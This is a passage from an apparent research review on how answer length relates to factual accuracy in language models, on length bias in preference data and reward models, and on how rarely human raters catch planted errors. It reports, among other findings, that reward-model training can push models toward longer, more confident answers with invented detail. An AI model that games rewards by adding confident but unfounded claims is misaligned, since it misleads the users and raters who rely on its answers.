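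The case for exhaustion is therefore fairly strong for GPT-4o, but it is indirect, because nobody looked inside the model to see what information it contained. One of the researchers' examples also fits the explanation poorly. In a 200-word answer about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of a high court in 2009, which the researchers mark as false. Its 100-word answer dated his time in that post from February 2010. The model had another date available and still gave the wrong one in the longer answer.

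### Where in the answer the errors fall

Min and colleagues found that later claims in a biography are less accurate even for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. *Know When To Stop* (2024) found the same pattern in several versions of Meta's Llama 2, which tended to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later, so stopping early could make an answer more accurate. Exhaustion and propagation both cause late errors, so we can't distinguish them by the position of errors alone.

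Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics. They asked 16 small open models these questions both one at a time and combined into a single long question for each topic. Almost all the models were more accurate when asked one question at a time. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

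The questions determined which facts the models had to give, so the models can't have left the hard ones for last. The order of the questions could still explain part of the fall in accuracy, if the model that wrote them from a Wikipedia article began with the most prominent facts. It wouldn't explain why the same question got worse answers in a long prompt than alone. For small models, then, writing about several things at once seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, beyond any effect of running out of facts they know well.

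Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report that errors come in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next one was right fell from 45% to 24%, and after four right answers it rose from 30% to 57%. They interpret this as errors compounding, but runs would appear even if no answer affected the next, because half their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. A model that gets four facts right is probably writing about a well-known topic.

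The best evidence that early errors lead to later ones comes from tasks that need no knowledge of the world. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, long tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying matrices. The models were more accurate early in the output than late. In one task, the models replaced each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The researchers edited what a model had already written, making correct letters wrong or wrong letters correct, and had it write the next letter again. Errors in the earlier text made the next letter less likely to be right, and the share of errors in the whole text so far mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters.

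The prompt in this task gives the model the whole rule, so the model can't run out of facts, and errors do propagate in current models. Length also had its own effect, but 95% of it had appeared by about the 67th letter. How much of this carries over to biographies is unclear. Zhao and colleagues falsified a detail or so at the start of an answer with about 60 claims, while Amit and colleagues found that the effect depends on the overall share of errors. So a few mistakes may do little, while an answer that is already mostly wrong may keep getting worse.

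*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers. However, its chart by position covers answers of up to about a dozen claims, far fewer than the 60 or so in Zhao and colleagues' biographies, so these answers may be too short for the easy facts to run out.

### When a brief answer is worse

An instruction to be brief can also raise the error rate. The evidence comes from Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems, with funding from the European Union, the French public bank Bpifrance and Google DeepMind. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) put questions based on satirical articles to 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No such plan existed, but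 one answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments.

Each model answered about 430 of these questions under neutral instructions, such as to answer the user's questions, and about 446 under instructions to answer briefly or in a few words. Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, did significantly worse when told to be brief, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

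Dora (2025) argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, a post on Giskard's website, that a good rebuttal takes more words than a false answer, so a model with little room repeats the falsehood. This is plausible, but Giskard didn't test it, and the scoring rules are evidence against it because a model passed if it said that it knew of no such event, which takes one short sentence. Another possibility is that the instruction "answer in a few words" makes the exchange look like a quiz, in which every question has an answer.

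The result is still an exception to the pattern in biographies. In these questions, a model is likely to state the false part first, and any correction would come in the extra sentences. Le Jeune and colleagues also scored answers differently, marking each whole answer right or wrong, so a long invention counted the same as a short one. The experiment therefore shows that brevity can make a model more likely to accept a false premise, but not that longer answers contain fewer false claims.

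The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the three models that judged the answers by majority vote were also among the models tested. Le Jeune and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and expected them to fail in different ways. Most of today's leading assistants are reasoning models.

### Models and subjects with more reliable facts

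If accuracy falls in long answers because models run out of facts, a model that knows more should be able to write for longer before its accuracy drops. No one appears to have published a repeat of Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a leading 2026 model, so the evidence on this is indirect.

GPT-4o made about a third as many errors on the 140 other subjects as on the 183 people, at both 100 and 500 words. Precision therefore fell by only 1.2 points on the other subjects, compared with four on the people. In both groups, though, the claims added in the longer answers were wrong nearly twice as often as the first ones. Knowing more about a subject seems to reduce errors at every length without making the later claims as accurate as the first.

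In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the doctor's reply was under 200 characters, the rewrites contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts as the original. Most models' precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on these short replies than on long ones, with Mistral's falling from 0.88 to 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length. It also added the least, which may explain its higher precision as much as better knowledge does.

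Several newer studies measure length and accuracy without controlling length, and their results differ. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, Gemini 3 Flash's hallucinated answers averaged 1,406 characters and its clean ones 287. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that wrong answers tend to be longer. Hard or open-ended questions may cause both long answers and errors. In *HalluCXR*, length didn't predict errors on narrow questions, where all the answers were short. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that wrote longer answers were more accurate. The researchers attribute this to ability, since GPT-5.5 came second with one of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. Comparisons between different models are weak evidence of what happens when one model writes more.

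The subject matters more than any of these differences. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT in 2023 had a precision of 80% on the best-known people and 16% on the most obscure. Extra claims are therefore riskiest where there is little reliable material, such as on the private life of a minor actor. On well-documented subjects they are still less accurate than the first claims, but judging by GPT-4o's results, only about 3% of them are wrong.

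Precision can rise rather than fall over the course of an answer when a question has one main answer and the model doesn't know it. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), answers that got the key information wrong had low precision at the start, but it rose as they went on because the background was mostly true. A longer answer could therefore have higher precision and still get the key fact wrong.

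## Preference records and reward models: how strongly they favour length and detail

Preference training will push a model towards longer answers, whose extra claims are less reliable, only if raters' recorded choices or the reward models trained on them favour length or detail. Researchers can measure this by counting how often raters preferred the longer answer in existing preference data, and by having reward models score answers of different lengths.

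### Always picking the longer answer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested a rule that ignores what an answer says and picks the longer one in every recorded pair. If length had nothing to do with the choices, the rule would match the record half the time. They applied it to three public datasets:

- **WebGPT** has 19,600 pairs of answers to open questions, and human raters chose the winners.
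- **Stack** has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question sites of StackExchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs of replies in a conversation, and nobody chose between them. A language model wrote both replies under different prompts, for example with an added instruction to be unhelpful, and the prompt decides which reply counts as the loser.

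They then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the small open model Llama 7B, and used it to score sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The last column gives the correlation between score and length within those sets, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the score rises in exact step with length.

| Dataset | Longer answer won | Reward model matched the record | Correlation of score with length |
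|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The human raters favoured length only mildly, picking the shorter answer in 44% of pairs. Yet of the three reward models, the one trained on their choices correlated most strongly with length, and it matched those choices only about six points more often than the rule did. RLCD used no human raters, so its figure mostly reflects how much less a model writes when prompted for a worse answer.

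### How a mild tilt becomes a strong one

Part of the explanation is that raters' choices vary from pair to pair, while a reward model's scores are fixed. Suppose a reward model learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score every longer answer ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, above the shorter one. Its predicted probabilities would be exactly right, but it would rank the longer answer first in every pair. Reinforcement learning maximises the score, so it would always push towards the longer answer, although raters picked the shorter one 44.3% of the time.

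Real reward models learn more than this, but their preference for length can be measured on the same scale as the raters'. If scores and lengths both follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This gives about 76% for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD, compared with 56%, 60% and 63% in the preference records. The comparison is rough, because the bell curves are an assumption and the scored answers are not the recorded pairs.

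Singhal and colleagues found a second cause by tracking how far the reward model scored the recorded winner above the loser in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most pairs stayed close to zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. The longer answer had usually won in the few pairs that the model ordered correctly and with confidence, while the shorter answer had usually won in the pairs it got confidently wrong. The model had therefore learned to favour length from a small set of easy examples and applied that preference everywhere. This pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

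To counter the preference for length, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data. They grouped pairs of answers by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in every group.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
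| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length and left a reward model barely better than chance. The loss of training pairs probably caused part of the drop, because accuracy fell by nearly nine points, while always choosing the longer answer beats chance by only 5.7 points. The drop therefore may not mean that the original model had learned little except length. On Stack, the balanced model still matched the recorded preference 61.9% of the time with almost no correlation with length, so a model can learn a good deal from upvotes besides length.

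RLCD's correlation hardly changed. The model may have been scoring something that comes with length, such as the amount of detail, which still separated preferred responses from rejected ones after balancing.

Singhal and colleagues got better results by adding pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to some other question. This maintained or slightly raised accuracy on all three datasets and cut the correlations with length to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43. Much of the original dependence on length was therefore unnecessary for predicting choices. However, this finding comes from small 2023 models trained on three datasets. Singhal and colleagues also trained a model with length as its only reward, which is covered with the training experiments.

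### Length or information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the winning and losing answers in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the winners were generally longer. They also had GPT-4 answer the same questions in three ways: with no special instruction, briefly with only the most crucial points, and in detail with every relevant aspect. Then they scored the answers with ten common reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest scores and the concise ones the lowest, with averages of 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for original and 1.16 for concise. (Each model has its own scale, so the averages are only a rough guide.)

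Cutting an answer down lowered its score by 2.07 points on average, while expanding it raised the score by 0.86. People also penalised brevity more than they rewarded detail in a small evaluation in which 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry compared GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%, where 50% would be a tie. This asymmetry matters for the illustration in the theory section, which gave every added claim the same number of points.

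Hu and colleagues explain such results by splitting an answer's quality into two parts. **Desirability** covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, and doesn't depend on length. **Information mass** is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it as conditional entropy, which grows with new content but not with repetition. On this account, long answers win because they usually contain more information.

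Their test used GPT-4 as the judge. They pasted an answer three times in a row, tripling its length without adding information, and the tripled version lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. They then had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared each set with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Information mass | Wins against the ordinary answer |
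|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

As answers grew from 355 to 708 words, their information mass rose by only 8%, but their win rate rose by 24 points. Past about 700 words the win rate fell, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a loss of desirability, such as less consistency. Length alone is therefore not enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer, but it can influence the choice. When comparing answers about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a redundant one of several hundred words, while people chose the more concise one.

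The evidence is weaker for reward models. Hu and colleagues did not run the pasted or padded answers through the ten reward models. The models' scores would rise from concise to detailed answers whether they tracked word count or information. Information mass also doesn't depend on truth, which matters more for hallucination. An invented prize adds about as much information mass as a real one. In principle a false claim lowers desirability, but the low-desirability answers in the test were biased, contradictory, illogical, padded or abusive. None was a sensible answer with a few plausible falsehoods, which is what a hallucinating assistant writes.

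### Whether a reward model notices a false claim

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested that case more directly. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 write answers to 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement for every 1,000 tokens into one copy of each answer, written by GPT-4o to fit the surrounding text, and similar true statements at the same places in the other copy. The two copies were otherwise identical and about equally long, so a reward model could not use length to pick the right one. A second version used harmful phrases instead of false facts, and the two versions together had 7,200 pairs.

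Huang and colleagues ran the test on two models. A **sequence classifier**, like the InstructGPT reward model, gives an answer a single number. A **generative model** is an ordinary chat model that writes its judgment as text. The generative model, GPT-4o, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It detected errors at the beginning or end more often than errors in the middle. The classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, held up better as answers got longer but did best on errors near the end. They suggest that this comes from its training on pairs of texts that start with the same instruction and differ only afterwards.

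In the rater model's terms, *d*, the chance that the rater catches a false claim, depends on where the claim appears. The classifier's pattern suits biographies better, since their errors tend to come late. GPT-4o's weakness in the middle would leave more of the invented detail unpenalized. Most everyday answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens, though, so position may matter little for them. Neither model is current, and GPT-4o wrote the inserted errors, which may differ from the mistakes a model makes when it runs out of facts.

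The main part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the winner out of four answers. For questions, conversations and writing tasks, GPT-4o scored each answer against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the winner beat its three rivals. For mathematical reasoning, a program checked which solutions were correct. The winners were longer in every category, but by very different amounts:

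| Task | Who decided the winner | Winner's average length (tokens) | Loser's average length (tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Language models | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | Language models | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Conversation | Language models | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | Language models | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Mathematical reasoning | Correctness check | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

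Length hardly mattered when correctness decided the winner. This pattern is consistent with a length bias in language-model judges but doesn't prove one. Longer answers often contain more useful information, as Huang and colleagues say in defence of their data, and many of the winners came from commercial models that are probably larger and better trained. The labels also look unstable. GPT-4o's scores had determined the winners, but when it compared all four answers to a question side by side, it picked the labelled winner only 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

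### Correcting for length can strengthen another bias

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some reward models now favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school mathematics, where a writer can lengthen or shorten a solution without making it less correct. An older reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa gave wordier solutions higher scores, while leading recent ones could overcorrect and give them lower scores. Shortening a biography, however, removes facts, so these results don't show that the same reward models would give a detailed biography a lower score.

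Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when a developer removes one bias and then trains on the corrected reward. They trained the small open model Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model from Skywork and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
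|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer got higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

With the penalty, the model became briefer, more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that a model must answer in its own words. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, nor did the model's tendency to give in when users push back.

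The rater model would predict a better result, because a penalty on each claim raises the threshold for including one, and the language model drops the claims it is least sure of. But a real penalty falls on tokens, including those that express doubt, so a model can save words and sound surer of itself by deleting "I think" or "probably". Lamparth and colleagues argue that this result is predictable, since reward models already tend to favour confidence. They don't show that the added confidence caused the wrong answers, which may also come from shorter replies leaving less room to work towards an answer. The experiment used one small model and short questions, so the effect on the claims in a long answer remains open.

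A simplified version of their mathematics explains why such trades are hard to foresee. Suppose a reward score equals *a* × length + *b* × confidence + *w* × quality, where each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the answers of the model before training. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, and σ the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality are unrelated. If the developer deletes the length term and trains to the optimum with a drift penalty of β, then, compared with training on the uncorrected score,

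change in average confidence = −ρ*a*/β

change in average quality = −σ*a*/β

If longer answers hedge more, ρ is negative and deleting the length term raises confidence. If longer answers are better, σ is positive and deleting the term lowers quality. With *a* = 1, β = 2, ρ = −0.4 and σ = 0.3, confidence rises by 0.2 standard deviations and quality falls by 0.15, even though the length term had no value in itself.

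The benchmark a developer uses to approve the correction may not reveal either correlation, because it scores a fixed set of answers, not the ones the trained model will go on to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can solve this problem, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models for which such a test gives identical results. After training on the same corrected reward, one improves without side effects, one improves but picks up another bias, one swaps one bias for another, and one gets worse because the correction removed something useful.

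They also retested a published method that adjusts scores to remove the influence of length, using five reward models. Across all questions together, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But raters and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same question, and within questions, scores still correlated with length. On a set of general requests, the four leading reward models scored longer answers lower after the adjustment, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five scored longer answers higher. The team also examined 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

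### What the records leave out

Longer answers may be better, so a tilt towards them is not by itself a mistake. About 10.5% of the claims that GPT-4o added to reach 500 words were wrong. For a rater who checks everything (*d* = 1), the average added claim still raises the score unless a false claim lowers it by more than about 8.5 times as much as a true one raises it. The 55.7% in WebGPT therefore fits the preference explanation as well as the checking explanation, and it also fits raters who like length for its own sake.

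To separate these, a dataset would have to record how many true and false claims each answer made. One could then estimate how much a rater's choice depends on each count, and how much it depends on length after controlling for both. Singhal and colleagues used upvotes, choices and prompts, and the prose part of Long-form RewardBench has verdicts from language models. None of these includes a count of false claims, and few datasets in this literature do.

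Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in their own words how an assistant should behave and then talked with several models. In these descriptions, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, and no other value came above 23%. The researchers then fact-checked 50 randomly chosen conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most of the conversations were about advice, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title by a real author.

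In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Even if all 12 responses were choices between a more and a less accurate answer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Nobody established why the two users chose as they did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that users were not always aware of the errors, which would favour the checking explanation. But a person can sincerely ask for truth in a survey and still accept a few wrong numbers in exchange for a more detailed answer, and the survey did not ask about that trade-off.

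Two other conversations suggest how much depends on the rater. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something, so *d* was high for that user and subject. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and took the accurate replies for propaganda. The rater model does not describe this second user, because under it raters sometimes miss false claims but never reject true ones. Raters who reject true claims can push a model away from accurate detail, and checking tools would help only if those raters trusted the tools.

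## Experiments on human judges: detail, errors and the chance to check

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could not tell whether their two users missed the mistakes in the answers they picked or noticed them and didn't mind. Experimenters who plant the errors themselves know which false claims a rater could have noticed, but not whether the rater did, unless they also ask the rater about accuracy or reveal the truth before the rater chooses.

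### Flawed long answers against correct short ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had people and language models compare answers to 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. They left out coding, mathematics and creative writing so that anyone could follow the questions. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question, and the researchers edited any that didn't follow the instructions. Six answers had about 100 words and six about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one about three minor errors and one about three major errors. The other two had spelling or grammar mistakes instead.

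Minor errors were usually invented names or wrong numbers. For example, one answer about stress recommended sleeping ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. Major errors were much easier to spot. The version of that answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The human judges were 377 American crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 also judged the answers. Each judge saw two answers to a question side by side and picked the better one or called a tie. The crowd workers judged all 5,280 pairs, and the experts judged a sample of 200.

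Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. Each version starts at 1000 and gains points when it wins. A version rated *D* points above another should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where 174 Elo points equal one point of reward.

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
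|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

All the judges liked the correct 100-word answer best. They differed over whether a long answer with errors was better than a short one without any. The ratings imply the following chances that the flawed 100-word answer beats the correct 50-word one, counting a tie as half a win:

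| Errors in the longer answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several minor | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Several major | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

Crowd workers treated major errors almost the same as minor ones. Anyone who noticed the advice about flute-playing yoga would presumably mind it more than a wrong number, so most of them probably missed it. They could have caught it by reading carefully, without a search engine. Wu and Aji made them wait at least 20 seconds before responding, but most people need closer to 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers.

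Experts rated answers 270 points lower for several major errors and 133 points lower for being half as long, while crowd workers rated them 66 and 121 points lower. Careless choices pull all of a judge's ratings towards 1000, so the ratio between the two penalties is more informative than their size. Experts penalised major errors about twice as heavily as brevity, and crowd workers about half as heavily. This fits the checking explanation, since the better readers gave the same flawed answers a lower rating. But the experts were different people, who may also have cared more about accuracy. A cleaner test would show the same raters the same pairs again with the errors marked.

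Wu and Aji also asked new questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which helps to separate noticing from minding. The ratings for the two versions that matter most here were:

| | Accuracy: crowd | Accuracy: experts | Accuracy: GPT-4 | Helpfulness: crowd | Helpfulness: experts | Helpfulness: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50 words | 963 | 1040 | 1158 | 983 | 979 | 1009 |
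| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1036 | 1044 | 993 | 1051 | 1069 | 1248 |

When crowd workers were asked only about accuracy, they rated the answer with about three errors higher than the one with none. They can't have been giving up accuracy for detail, because the question didn't ask about detail. They seem to have thought the longer answer was more accurate. Experts rated the two as equally accurate, so they probably missed most of the minor errors too. That makes the experts' nearly equal overall ratings of the two answers, 1024 and 1029, weak evidence that they knowingly accepted errors.

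GPT-4 behaved differently. It rated the short answer as more accurate and the flawed one as more helpful, and it favored the flawed one overall, 1206 to 1096. Wu and Aji also read the reasons GPT-4 gave and found that it sometimes preferred an answer with several *major* errors to the short correct one even after detecting errors.

The checking explanation can't account for this, and a fact-checking tool wouldn't change such a judge's choice. But it happened only sometimes, and GPT-4 generally rated answers with major errors far below the short correct ones. The prompt also told GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, so some of the preference came from the instructions. This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and newer models may weigh errors differently.

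The human results also have limits. With 200 comparisons spread over twelve versions, each version came up about 33 times, so small gaps in the experts' ratings mean little. Individual judgements were erratic too. Crowd workers and experts agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How many errors raters find

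Error detection rates are easier to estimate when someone has checked the same kind of answers carefully. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowd workers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked whether it contained particular kinds of error.

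The researchers then used hidden instructions to vary the tone of the answers, asking the models to sound cautious and uncertain in one case and authoritative and persuasive in another. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

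| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they marked errors in only about a fifth as many ordinary answers as the researchers did. They probably caught an even smaller share of individual false claims, because some of the answers they marked may have been correct, and they could mark an answer with several errors after finding only one. A strict rater in the rater model has to catch one in four false claims to stop rewarding invented ones, so even a fifth would be too few.

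Pay may explain part of this. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for marking errors in a pair of answers, and the median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour. That suggests workers spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error, while Min and colleagues' freelancers spent ten to sixteen minutes on one biography. Raters who only gave overall scores earned 30 pence a pair, so they probably spent about half as long, and nobody told them to check anything.

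Tone had a large effect. Crowd workers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. They also received the lowest quality scores, so a reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalise the more accurate style.

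The researchers' error rates are rough. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five versions of the instructions, each rate is based on about 60 answers, of which roughly 6 to 15 had errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But even if they overcounted errors by half, the crowd workers would have missed most of the errors in every style except the cautious one.

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing the request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This is weaker support for the preference explanation than it appears, because the error marks came from crowd workers who had missed most of the factual errors. An answer counted as error-free if the workers missed all its errors, which would make errors seem to matter less than they do.

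A newer pilot study, reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also found that people rarely notice factual errors. The researchers were preparing an experiment on assistants that ask clarifying questions and needed to know which planted mistakes people would notice. Each of the 21 people recruited online reviewed three recommendations for everyday decisions. One recommendation was correct, one contradicted a fact in its own source, and one broke a requirement that the user had set. Six people identified the broken requirement and one identified the factual error, so the researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment.

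With only 21 people, the true detection rate for that kind of factual error could be anywhere from near zero to about 24%. The comparison with the broken requirement is still informative, because participants could find that mistake just by comparing the recommendation with a short list of requirements, while finding the factual error meant comparing it with the source. People may also overestimate how much checking they do. In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI.

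### When detail makes an answer look accurate

The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment missed errors and also rated the longer, flawed answers as more accurate, as though the detail were evidence that the answer was right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by keeping a model's answer fixed and changing only the length of the explanation.

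The 179 participants in this experiment each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some had multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others had trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, with about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Each length came in three tones, from "not sure" to "sure".

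People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

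Raters who care only about accuracy can therefore still prefer more detailed answers. If they take length as a sign that an answer is correct, they will favour the longer answer more strongly the more they care about accuracy. Their choices would look like a taste for detail, but unlike a real one, this preference should disappear once they learn which claims are false.

The participants had few ways to check. Steyvers and colleagues told those with trivia questions not to look anything up, and the multiple-choice questions were hard for people without special training. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The experiments also differ from preference training because nobody compared two answers, and the extra words supported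 a single answer. Added detail in a biography, such as a list of prizes, makes new claims, so the effect may not carry over.

Participants responded strongly to stated doubt. In all three groups, "not sure" lowered their confidence and "sure" raised it. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the ratings where the tone matched the model's internal estimate of whether it was right. In this subset, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (They didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, probably because they had no better answer to switch to.) So people do use information about accuracy when an answer provides it in a form they can understand.

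Raters' overall opinion of an answer can also affect how they judge its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with an unrelated request. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, so the mismatch shouldn't have affected how many factual errors people found, but crowd workers marked more of them in the mismatched answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then judge each kind of error to match it.

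This makes one of their findings about length hard to interpret. Overall scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, and then fell. Crowd workers marked more factual errors in the shortest and longest answers than in medium-length ones. The long answers probably did contain more errors. The short ones may have too, or the raters may have marked errors in short answers they simply disliked.

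### Choosing with the truth in view

To test the preference explanation directly, an experimenter has to make sure the rater knows about the error. Psychologists did this long before chatbots, in research on how people judge estimates. In the three studies of *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates that were either more precise or more likely to be right. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the choices. The experimenters told respondents that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, then asked which estimate was better, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. Ninety percent chose 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the right answer.

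Poor checking can't explain this, since the respondents knew that the estimate they preferred was wrong. Yaniv and Foster explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by comparing the error with the precision the estimate claims:

normalized error = |*t* − *m*| / *g*

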